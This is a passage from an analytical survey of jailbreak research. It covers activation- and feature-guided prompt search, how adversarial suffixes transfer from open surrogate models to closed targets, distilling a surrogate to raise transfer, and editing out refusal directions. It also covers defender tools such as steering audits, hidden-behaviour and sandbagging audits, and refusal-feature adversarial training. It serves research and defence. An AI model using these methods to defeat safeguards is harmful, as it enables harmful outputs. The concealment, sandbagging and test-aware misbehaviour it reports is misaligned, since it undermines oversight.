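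In another test, they trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt suggested that someone was testing it, then searched for text that would trigger this behaviour. A search that raised the probability of wrong answers never found text resembling the trigger. When the search instead used a probe trained to recognise the trigger, its prompts produced the behaviour nearly every time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this search used information that was not available from the output score. The result supports using internal signals in general, but the successful signal came from a probe, not an SAE feature.

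### Editing features and turning them back into text

Shu and colleagues' Sparse Feature Perturbation Framework (SFPF) averages the SAE features of prompts that have already worked as attacks and selects the strongest features. It then runs a new prompt through Llama 2 7B and strengthens those features at one layer. Finally, it replaces each altered vector with a token whose own vector is similar, and sends the resulting text to Qwen3 32B.

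Shu and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack because Qwen3 receives only the finished text. The method reads and edits the hidden layers of a surrogate model, Llama 2, so the attack needs white-box access to Llama 2 and black-box access to Qwen3. It does not score candidates and improve them, so it is not a search in the usual sense.

The paper compares SFPF with DRA, which disguises a request and has the target reconstruct it, and with the template-based random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues:

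| Starting prompt | Success without SFPF | Success with SFPF |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 29% |
| DRA | 73% | 79% |
| Random search with template | 77% | 95% |

SFPF alone did much worse than either baseline, so the case for it depends on the gains from adding it to them. Those gains are hard to attribute to the features, because the paper doesn't compare SFPF with random edits of the same size or with versions that use a probe or the refusal direction. Hughes and colleagues showed that random spelling changes can be enough to jailbreak a model, and SFPF changes the text considerably. The researchers also chose the marked features without comparing attacks with harmless prompts, so some may be active in almost any text. The 29% is probably a little high too, because it comes from the layer that did best on the evaluation requests.

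The judge's scores add further doubt. It rated each reply's safety from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.7 counted as a success. Adding SFPF to DRA raised the success rate by six points but also made the replies safer on average, raising the mean score from 0.31 to 0.46. With the random search, the attack became stronger by both measures. Shu and colleagues measured how closely the new text resembled the original, but not its perplexity, so the experiment doesn't show whether feature edits produce fluent prompts.

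### When features change but the model's reading does not

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily small changes to a text alter its features. They adapted GCG to change or add a single token and tried four aims. These are the results for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B:

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
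| Change the whole set of active features | Overlap with the original set fell to 20–30% |
| Make the whole set resemble that of an unrelated text | Overlap with the unrelated text nearly doubled |
| Switch one feature on or off, without another text as a guide | Switching on consistently failed |
| Switch one feature on or off to match an unrelated text | Worked for more than 60% of features |

Switching features off was easiest, with success rates of about 90%. Switching features on failed for those that the text hardly activated, probably because many of them never activate on any text. The figures are averages over all positions where the token could go, so the best position would usually give a larger change. The trends were similar on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

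Li and colleagues used probes to check whether the model's activations still showed the text's general subject or tone, but they did not test whether the model still refused. Across three models and four kinds of text, the changes raised the probes' miss rate by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful requests. The models' summaries of the texts also rarely mentioned the new token. These results suggest that the models still processed the texts in much the same way, though a broad label can stay the same despite many smaller changes. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

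Part of the effect may come from the measure, which records only which features are active. If a feature's cutoff is 5, lowering its raw value from 5.1 to 4.9 switches it off although the activation has hardly changed, and the measure counts this the same as losing a strong feature. But in several published examples, a feature among the ten strongest fell below thousandth place, so not all the changes were marginal.

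A jailbreak search can therefore find a prompt that gets a good feature score without bringing the model any closer to complying. If one token can switch off a refusal feature while the model still represents the request as harmful, the search may find that token first and stop there. The refusal features that Yeo and colleagues identified look like safer targets, since they weakened much more in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones. However, nobody had optimised those prompts against the features, and a search that did could find exceptions where the features are weak but the model still refuses.

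This could explain why the SAE version of IRIS did poorly on Llama 3, but the search may instead have failed to lower the features at all. Measuring the features in the unsuccessful suffixes would distinguish the two explanations. If the values were low, the search reached its target and the target was wrong. If they were high, the optimiser was probably at fault, and a better search method might still make the features useful.

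Li and colleagues also replaced single words with synonyms. This changed about 30% of the active features, but never turned on or off any of the individual features they were tracking. A synonym search like LatentBreak would therefore get a noisy score if it used the whole set of features, and no information if it used only whether one feature is on. How strongly that feature activates might be more useful, but they did not report it for this test.

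### The missing comparison

No 2026 paper appears to have directly compared SAE-guided prompt search with probe-guided or output-only search. *CRaFT* (2026) comes fairly close, because it tests AutoDAN and other prompt attacks on the same four benchmarks as methods that suppress SAE features. But those methods edit the model's activations while it runs, which requires control of the model, so their results don't show whether the features help find adversarial prompts.

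A direct comparison could keep the IRIS search fixed and change only its internal signal, using in turn the refusal direction, a probe, Yeo and colleagues' refusal features and a random set of features. It would also need a strong output-only baseline, such as the search in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which uses detailed feedback from a judge to decide how to revise each prompt. That search averaged 89.8% success across five open models and two sets of requests, with ten queries to the target per request. It needs neither access to the target's activations nor a trained SAE.

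## Why a prompt found on one model works on another

A search guided by activations has to run on an open model, the surrogate, so it helps against a closed model only if the prompts it finds transfer. The results so far vary widely. The best IRIS suffix from Llama 3 8B worked on most requests to GPT-4o, while the suffixes from subspace rerouting rarely worked on any other model. The success rate of probe-guided AutoDAN prompts on new models ranged from 4% to 81%. Transfer is more likely when the prompt works reliably on the surrogate and when the surrogate and target represent text in similar ways, which explains part of this variation. A target that refuses firmly can still resist a prompt that meets both conditions.

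### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested both conditions on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 adversarial inputs, and had every model answer each input ten times. A judge rated each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). An input's strength on a model is the average of its ten ratings, and its success is the highest of the ten. The repetition mattered because nearly one input in five received both the lowest and the highest rating.

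The activations of two models can't be compared number by number, since the vectors may differ in length and the same information may lie along different directions. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model, recorded the activation at the last token four fifths of the way up, and listed every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. If G₁ and G₂ are the two models' sets of links from prompts to their neighbours, then

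similarity = (links in both G₁ and G₂) / (links in G₁ or G₂)

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | How do I stop a Python program? | How do I kill weeds? |
| How do I stop a Python program? | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I kill a Python process? |
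| How do I kill weeds? | How do I care for a lawn? | How do I kill a Python process? |
| How do I care for a lawn? | How do I kill weeds? | How do I kill weeds? |

The models share two of the six distinct links, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Model A groups the questions by topic, while model B gives more weight to the word "kill". Replacing that word would probably move the first question further in B than in A, so a rewording that gets an answer from B might have little effect on A.

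For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then asked how well an input's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on the other (the target). They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, and the researchers averaged the two directions for each pair of models. No pair with high similarity had a low value, but pairs with low similarity varied, and some had high values. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the value rose more steadily with similarity.

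This measure depends on how the inputs rank, not on how many transfer. A target could resist 99% of the inputs and still get a perfect score if the other 1% were the strongest on the source. Similar models also tend to come from the same developer and have similar training data and safety training, and any of these could be the real reason they share weaknesses.

### Training a surrogate to resemble its target

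Angell and colleagues changed the similarity between two models directly, to separate its effect from these other explanations. They gave a model from one family (the teacher) 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless, and trained an open model from another family (the student) on the answers. They also mixed in 5,120 of the student's own earlier refusals to keep it from forgetting how to refuse.

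Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, in the pair where Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B. If two models share a fraction s of their neighbours, the similarity is s/(2 − s), so this pair went from sharing about 44 neighbours per hundred to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. After training, inputs that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher, whatever cutoff for "strong" the researchers used. They also ran GCG on the students before and after training, with target replies made from the trained student as in IRIS. The suffixes found after training transferred better in all three pairs.

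This experiment supports a causal reading because it changed only the surrogate and kept the target and the requests the same. The student also could not have copied the teacher's answers to jailbreaks, since its training data contained none. But the training may also have changed how easily the student can be jailbroken. If the added refusals made it harder to jailbreak, fewer inputs would count as strong on it, and those few might be the ones that work on most models. Training the same student on a different teacher's harmless answers, with the same refusals, would test this. The sample is also small, with three pairs and one training run for each, and transfer did not increase consistently with similarity.

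This method appeals to attackers because it needs only black-box access and ordinary questions, which give the provider little reason for suspicion. It may be less useful when an open model related to the target already exists, since training a small Llama model on a larger one's answers hardly changed how similar the two were.

### What a transferable suffix does to the activations

Angell and colleagues define strength by the surrogate's replies, so an output-only search can measure it too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* looked for corresponding signs in the activations. For each of four open models, it generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model.

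The paper defines a suffix's *push* as how much it lowers the activation's projection onto the refusal direction, and its *orthogonal shift* as how far it moves the activation perpendicular to that direction. In the two-dimensional Python example, suppose one suffix moves the refused question from (3, 2) to (1, 0) and another moves it to (−3, 3). Both lower the projection from 3.4 to 0.6, so both have a push of 2.8. The first has an orthogonal shift of 0.4, and the second has an orthogonal shift of 5.4.

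A regression estimated how each quantity relates to success with the others held fixed. In the table below, the first four rows concern transfer to other requests on the same model, and the last two transfer between models. The right-hand column refers to the projection of the request before any suffix is added.

| Where the suffix transfers | Push | Orthogonal shift | Request's own projection |
|---|---|---|---|
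| Within Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 |
| Within Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 |
| Within Llama 2 7B | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 |
| Within Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | 0.53 | not significant |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.34 | 0.53 | −1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B → Llama 3.2 1B | not significant | not significant | not significant |

A rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 if the coefficient is 1, and by about 20 if it is 3. Push had a large positive effect within every model and was the strongest predictor on all but Vicuna, where the request itself mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, positive on some models and negative on others. In separate regressions, similarity in meaning between a suffix's original request and the one it was tried on explained at most 5% of the variation, so a suffix made for one topic can work on a quite different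 one.

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen, but suffixes found on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama 3.2, which left too few successes to analyze with the regression. The averages that Angell and colleagues used would hide this asymmetry. Similarity between the models can't explain it, because similarity is the same in both directions. The simplest explanation is that Qwen is much easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.2.

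Push may predict success partly because a model that is about to comply will often show a large push, whatever caused it. Changing the search gives better evidence of what causes success. When the researchers rewarded push in GCG's objective on Llama 3.2, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised them from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. Both gains come from the best of six weights. Some of the other weights made the attack worse than ordinary GCG, and even the improved success rates are below 3%. IRIS gained far more from a similar idea, but it penalised refusal at every layer of a larger model.

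Rewording the requests gave the expected result, but a weaker one. Requests whose new wording pointed less along the refusal direction were slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

### Suffixes that do not transfer

Zou and colleagues' original GCG paper led many readers to expect that a suffix found on a few open models would work on almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the search on three of the original combinations of source models, made three suffixes for each, and counted only the increase in harmful replies over the same requests without a suffix.

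The suffixes worked on some models, such as Guanaco 7B, but the average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. These three had been trained by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. Most of the models on which the suffixes worked had been trained only to imitate good replies. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Among the closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but found little transfer to GPT-4. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title but still describes the transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

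These failures are more consistent with the later findings than they seem. Many of the suffixes were weak even on the models they were made on, so they had little effect to transfer. Those made on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points, and two of the three made on both Llama 2 models got no harmful replies from either. Three suffixes per combination is also a small sample when suffixes vary as much as Huang and colleagues found. If one suffix in 20 transferred well, a sample of three would include none that did 86% of the time (0.95³). Meade and colleagues accept that transferable suffixes may exist and conclude only that GCG doesn't find them reliably.

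Similarity between models isn't enough to make a prompt transfer either. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models, using a small set of added weights, to make suffix searches get stuck or produce recognisable suffixes. When they tried suffixes made on each original model on its adapted version, the success rate fell to zero for all three. (They count a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contains one of the planted marker tokens, but suffixes from the original models had no particular reason to contain these rare tokens.) Some suffixes made on the adapted models still worked on the originals.

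The adapted Qwen and Llama models lost less than two percentage points on a test of general knowledge, so they probably still represented harmless prompts much as before. If so, they were highly similar to the originals but attacks didn't transfer, a combination that Angell and colleagues never observed. Angell and colleagues measured similarity using only harmless prompts, which wouldn't reveal a change that affects only strange suffixes. Du and colleagues built the adaptation to block suffix attacks, so their result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect.

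### Transfer compared with querying the target

Du and colleagues also report how well suffixes found on the unmodified models worked on other models. They found these suffixes with a version of GCG that other researchers had designed for transfer.

| Model searched | Success on that model | Average on four other open models | Average on three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 10% | 10% |
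| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 21% | 15% |
| Vicuna 13B | 81% | 16% | 2% |

The search succeeded least often on Llama 3, but the suffixes found there transferred best. A suffix may need a larger push to overcome a model that refuses firmly, which would also help it work on other models. This would also fit the transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, which was stronger in one direction than the other. The closed models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini accounts for a good part of the successes on them. The comparison doesn't include the requests without a suffix, so Gemini might have answered some of them anyway.

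Attacks that query a closed model directly usually do better than transfer. The strongest black-box attack that He and colleagues tested succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5, with up to 20 calls per request. An attacker who relies on transfer could use the same 20 calls to try 20 different suffixes. The attempts aren't independent, but if they were, and each had a 15% chance of working, at least one would work 96% of the time. Transfer is most useful when the attacker can't send many harmful requests without losing the account, or wants one universal suffix to reuse.

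*xJailbreak* (Lee, Ni and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by using a surrogate's activations to guide the rewriting of prompts for another model. At each step, an agent trained by reinforcement learning picks one of ten general instructions for rewriting a request, and a helper model carries it out. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and the attack stops if the answer counts as a success. Like SFPF, the method needs white-box access only to the surrogate, here a Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction erased.

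The agent's reward has two parts. One comes from the surrogate's last layer, where H is the average activation for harmful prompts, B the average for harmless ones, M the midpoint between them and N the activation for the rewritten prompt:

d = 2 (B − H)·(N − M) / ‖B − H‖²

This value, d, is the projection onto the refusal direction, reversed and rescaled so that it equals −1 at the harmful average and +1 at the harmless one. The reward uses log(1 + d) when d is positive and −log(1 − d) when it is negative, which reduces the influence of extreme values. The other part of the reward is a score of 1, 0 or −1 that the helper model gives for how well the rewrite keeps the original aim.

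In the Python example, d is −0.76 for the refused question and 0.84 for the rewording "Which command stops a Python process?" The rewording's surrogate score is 0.61 and its score for the aim is 1, so with equal weights its reward is (0.61 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.80. A question about pet pythons with the same projection would score −1 for the aim, and its reward would be (0.61 − 1)/2 ≈ −0.20. The score for the aim therefore counters the drift that was a problem for subspace rerouting.

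Lee and colleagues trained the agent against Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on 100 new requests to each of four models:

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% | 63% | 78% | 75% |
| Without the surrogate's score | 64% | 58% | 36% | 63% |
| Without the score for the aim | 74% | 31% | 60% | 47% |
| Instructions picked at random | 77% | 62% | 63% | 73% |

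The full method averaged 74%, and picking instructions at random, which uses neither score, averaged 69%. Removing the surrogate's score lowered the average to 55%, but the agent trained without it did worse than random picking on every model, so random picking is the fairer baseline. Compared with random picking, the full method gained 15 points on GPT-4o-mini and one to three points on the other models, where the difference could easily be chance. Most of the success came from the rewriting instructions and the repeated attempts, much as it did in Mechanistic AutoDAN on the two smaller models.

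The same helper model also wrote the rewrites, supplied the activations and judged the results, so the agent learned to get high ratings from that model. The comparison with rival attacks is even harder to interpret, because the paper reports more successes than valid answers for two of them, even though a success requires a valid answer.

### How good the available surrogates are

If transfer depends on similarity, it matters how closely open models follow the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag is the time open models took to match scores the closed models had already reached. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of ability. *How far behind are open models?*,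 an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on tests whose questions are private (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months).

An attacker can therefore download a surrogate about as capable as the best closed models of a few months earlier. But capability is only a rough guide to similarity, because two models can get the same test scores while grouping prompts differently and refusing for different reasons. The attacker also cannot calculate the similarity measure that Angell and colleagues use, because it requires the activations of both models. The attacker would have to compare surrogates by trying the prompts found on each one against the target, or train a surrogate on the target's harmless answers without being able to check how similar the two had become.

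The published experiments are also far from this limit. None of the gradient searches for transferable suffixes described here used a surrogate with more than 14 billion parameters, and their closed targets date from 2025 or earlier. Searching on a much larger model would take far more computation per candidate, and nobody has shown whether the resulting prompts would transfer better to today's closed models than prompts found on Llama 3 8B.

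## What defenders can do with the same internal access

An attacker jailbreaking a closed model has to search on a surrogate and hope that the prompts transfer. The model's developer can search on the model itself, read its activations and retrain it afterwards. Representation-guided search should therefore help developers more than attackers. This assumes that having the exact model makes a large difference, that internal access makes the search more efficient, and that a developer can repair the weaknesses it finds.

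### The developer's advantage, premise by premise

There is good evidence that a developer with internal access can find more effective attacks on a model than an attacker who has to search on a different one. Du and colleagues' suffixes for Qwen2.5 7B would have given a developer testing that model an 89% success rate, while an attacker using it as a surrogate would have averaged 10% on other models. This advantage disappears when a company builds its service on an open model, because an attacker can download the same weights, search on them for as long as necessary, and send the service only the finished prompt.

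It is less clear that internal access makes the search more efficient. With the best probe, Mechanistic AutoDAN took about 6% less time per success on the 27B model. In a rough comparison on three small models, random search with a template, which reads only token probabilities, did better than subspace rerouting. A developer can read those probabilities too. Developers also don't face rate limits or account bans, but these advantages help an output-only search just as much.

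A developer can also change the model directly instead of searching for prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompt attacks with six tampering attacks, which alter a model's activations or weights. The tampering attacks needed fewer passes through the model than the best prompt attacks. Tampering is useful for testing only if the altered model's failures reveal something about the unaltered model.

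Retraining on the prompts that a search finds helps, but mostly against similar prompts. In Mura and colleagues' tests, R2D2, whose training targeted GCG-style attacks, withstood GCG but not TAP. The extra safety training that Ehghaghi and colleagues examined made PAIR less successful but GCG more successful. A developer who retrains on prompts from one kind of search may fix one weakness and make another worse.

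### One success is enough for an attacker

An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so a developer has to deal with all of them. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If retraining lowers the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000, 100 attempts give the attacker only a 1% chance, and it takes 100 times as many to get back to 63%. That may be enough protection for a closed model, because the provider can suspend an account long before its ten-thousandth harmful request. With an open model, the attacker can make all 10,000 attempts on their own hardware, where no provider can suspend them.

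Anyone who holds the weights also has easier options than searching for prompts. Che and colleagues tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. After representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. For every method that left the model generally useful, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge.

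Removing refusal is just as easy. In *WRDO*, Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) tested a public toolkit that edits the refusal direction out of a model's weights. Its default settings raised Qwen3 8B's compliance with HarmBench requests from 7% to 87%, and their own method reached 97%. Someone who can edit a private copy of a model this way doesn't need adversarial prompts, so they gain little from a better way to find them.

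The value of representation-guided search therefore depends on what the attacker can do to the copy of the model that answers the request:

| Target | Attacker's access | Who gains from internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | A surrogate for searching, prompts for the target | Mainly the developer |
| Someone else's service built on an open model | The same weights, but no control over the service's copy | Both sides |
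| Attacker's own copy of an open model | Full control | Hardly anyone, since editing is easier |

Representation-guided search matters most to developers of closed models and to companies that run services on open ones. Developers about to release a model's weights can use it to learn how the model will behave for ordinary users, but not how safe the model will be if someone edits those weights.

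### An audit of eight open models by steering

*Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used activation steering to audit eight open models, all from 2024 or 2025. The paper was presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and posted in April 2026.

The researchers identified a direction associated with jailbreaking in each model and added it to the activations at different strengths. A model keeps refusing when the steering is weak and produces gibberish when it is very strong. The audit first finds these two limits, then tries strengths between them and keeps the one that produces the most compliance on ten validation requests.

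They found the direction in two ways. Universal steering trains a predictor on labelled prompts, takes the direction to which its predictions are most sensitive, and steers every layer. Representation engineering takes the main axis along which pairs of contrasting prompts differ, and steers only the layers that matter most. These are the shares of 100 test requests with which each model complied:

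| Model | Universal steering | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 91% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Results from universal steering and representation engineering differ by more than 50 percentage points on three models, so a low figure may reflect a poor choice of direction more than a robust model. An auditor would have judged the small Phi model safe using only universal steering, and the large one safe using only representation engineering. The higher of the two results is at least 55% for every model except gpt-oss-120b.

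Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that larger Llama, Qwen and Phi models are more vulnerable, but the better results rise with size only in Llama and Qwen, and fall in Phi and one other family. They take the small steering strengths that worked on Llama as more evidence of vulnerability. But activations can be much larger in one model than in another, so steering strengths are comparable only after dividing each by the typical length of its model's activations.

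Grok-4 both wrote the test requests and judged the replies. Agarwal and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, but those models refused.

The 0% for gpt-oss-120b means the search found no useful strength, because the model went from refusals to gibberish without complying in between. The model is still vulnerable to adversarial prompts, since CodeAttack usually succeeded against it in He and colleagues' tests.

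### From a steered failure to a prompt

Even if steering makes a model comply, there may be no prompt that has the same effect. Mishra and colleagues proved that a prompt almost surely can't reproduce a steered activation exactly. They also searched for such prompts by brute force, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and checking whether its activation matched the given one. This recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token on all three models they tested. When they took the nearest match at each position instead, they usually got back the original harmful request, which the models refused as before.

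These results concern activations, but an auditor cares about behaviour. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text attack on seven models. On six of them, the text attack avoided stock refusal phrases on 77% to nearly 100% of requests, and steering did so on at least 98%. On the seventh, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand changes to its activations, only steering worked. An auditor using steering to predict whether the text attack would work would therefore have been right about six models and wrong about the one with the strongest defence. The two methods agree less than these figures suggest, because some of the models avoided the stock phrases on about half the requests without any attack.

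Che and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale, with 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget the biology knowledge. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65. When the UK AI Security Institute ran a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. The success of several other tampering attacks, including changes to activations, also correlated with that of the prompt attacks. An auditor could therefore use the result of fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of how much knowledge an unknown prompt might recover.

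The estimate is less reliable for refusal. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine models, and fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts. But they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompt attacks, which they attribute to the small number of models. Nearly all of the 65 earlier models are successive snapshots from eight training runs, so they are also less varied than 65 separately trained models would be.

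Steering could predict jailbreaks more accurately if it affected the model more like prompts do. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods don't reproduce how prompts change activations. Most add the same vector with the same strength at every token, whereas a prompt affects some tokens more than others. Calculating the strength separately for each token worked better, although ordinary prompts still worked better for complex instructions. Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of steering also improves jailbreak prediction.

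Developers already steer closed models in their own tests. Mishra and colleagues report that Anthropic found almost no unsafe replies from Claude 4.5 in standard safety tests, but found more when it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. In one trial with that awareness suppressed, the model showed misaligned behaviour in 8% of cases. A developer can investigate such a result whether or not a user could cause it, but to show that users are at risk, it still has to find a prompt that produces the behaviour.

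### Auditors with and without internal access

Researchers have compared auditors with different levels of access mainly on a related task, in which the auditor must find a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting itself, and was further trained not to admit it. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

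With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using activations. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts. Depending on the tool, the target then continued raw text, wrote the user's next message, or completed a reply the auditor had begun. An ordinary chat user can't make the target do any of these, so the result is stronger evidence for output-only auditing than for strict black-box access.

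The value of tools that use activations depended on how the researchers had trained the target. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of target, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

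Part of the problem was how the agent used the tools. Some produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable agent might get more from the same tools.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested auditors on models that hide their abilities. Black-box detection failed, and probes looked promising but were hard to calibrate and check. The auditors correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two of five once they could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration made every model that was hiding an ability reveal it, so being able to train the models proved more useful than inspecting their internals. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five black-box techniques never detected a model's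 hidden loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured.

None of these experiments directly tests jailbreak search. Internal access should help more with finding jailbreaks than with finding hidden behaviours, because someone looking for jailbreaks knows that the goal is compliance and can train a probe for refusal in advance. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour doesn't know what to measure. Outside auditors can seldom test this, because they generally have only black-box access to models before release, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes.

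### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

A developer can also use the refusal direction to train a model without searching for prompts at all. In ordinary adversarial training, the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. R2D2 does this by running GCG, which takes thousands of passes through the model for each training step. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replaced the search with a direct edit. Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests while the edit removes the refusal direction from its activations in a share p of cases. The loss is roughly

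L = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(answer | harmless request)

To lower the first term, the model has to recognise harm from the rest of the activation. In the two-dimensional example, one harmful prompt was at (3, 3) and one harmless prompt at (0, −1). Removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) moves both to (0.48, −0.36), so the model can no longer tell them apart. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and ReFAT trains it to use more of them. Training changes the activations, so Yu and colleagues recalculate the direction every few steps.

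The method assumes that most jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. On all three models they tested, the prompts shifted activations away from refusal. When the researchers reset the refusal component to its average for plain harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working. This extends what Arditi and colleagues found with a single suffix. But adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so resetting it might block almost any prompt, regardless of how it works. The result therefore shows that a strong refusal signal is enough to stop these attacks, but not that they worked only by weakening that signal.

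The table gives attack success rates after different kinds of training, averaged over three judges. "Edit" means removing the refusal direction while the model answers, and the last column gives the number of forward passes per training step. CAT and LAT are adversarial training methods that use gradients to disturb the model's inputs and activations, respectively.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: GCG | PAIR | Edit | Mistral 7B: GCG | PAIR | Edit | Passes |
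|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | – |
| Refusals only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% | 2,566 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | – | – | – | 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 1.5 |

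ReFAT was the best defence against PAIR on both models, but CAT and LAT did slightly better against GCG on Llama. ReFAT's large lead against the edit is less surprising, since it trains on that edit. Yu and colleagues say ReFAT takes about 1,700 times less computation than R2D2, but that figure counts only forward passes. With backward passes included, the ratio is about 1,000.

The training reduced general ability only slightly. Llama still answered about 97% of XSTest's safe questions that sound dangerous, while Mistral's rate fell from 92% to 88%. This was a fairly easy test, because the training data included 150 other XSTest questions. The attacks tested didn't include random search with a template, which is much more effective than GCG against the original Llama 3 8B.

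Circuit breakers, unlike refusal training, fine-tune the model so that its activations on harmful text become orthogonal to what they were before, while those on ordinary text stay close to the original. A model that begins a harmful reply should then be unable to continue it coherently. The protection is partial, since IRIS succeeded against two such models.

### Sparse autoencoders as defences

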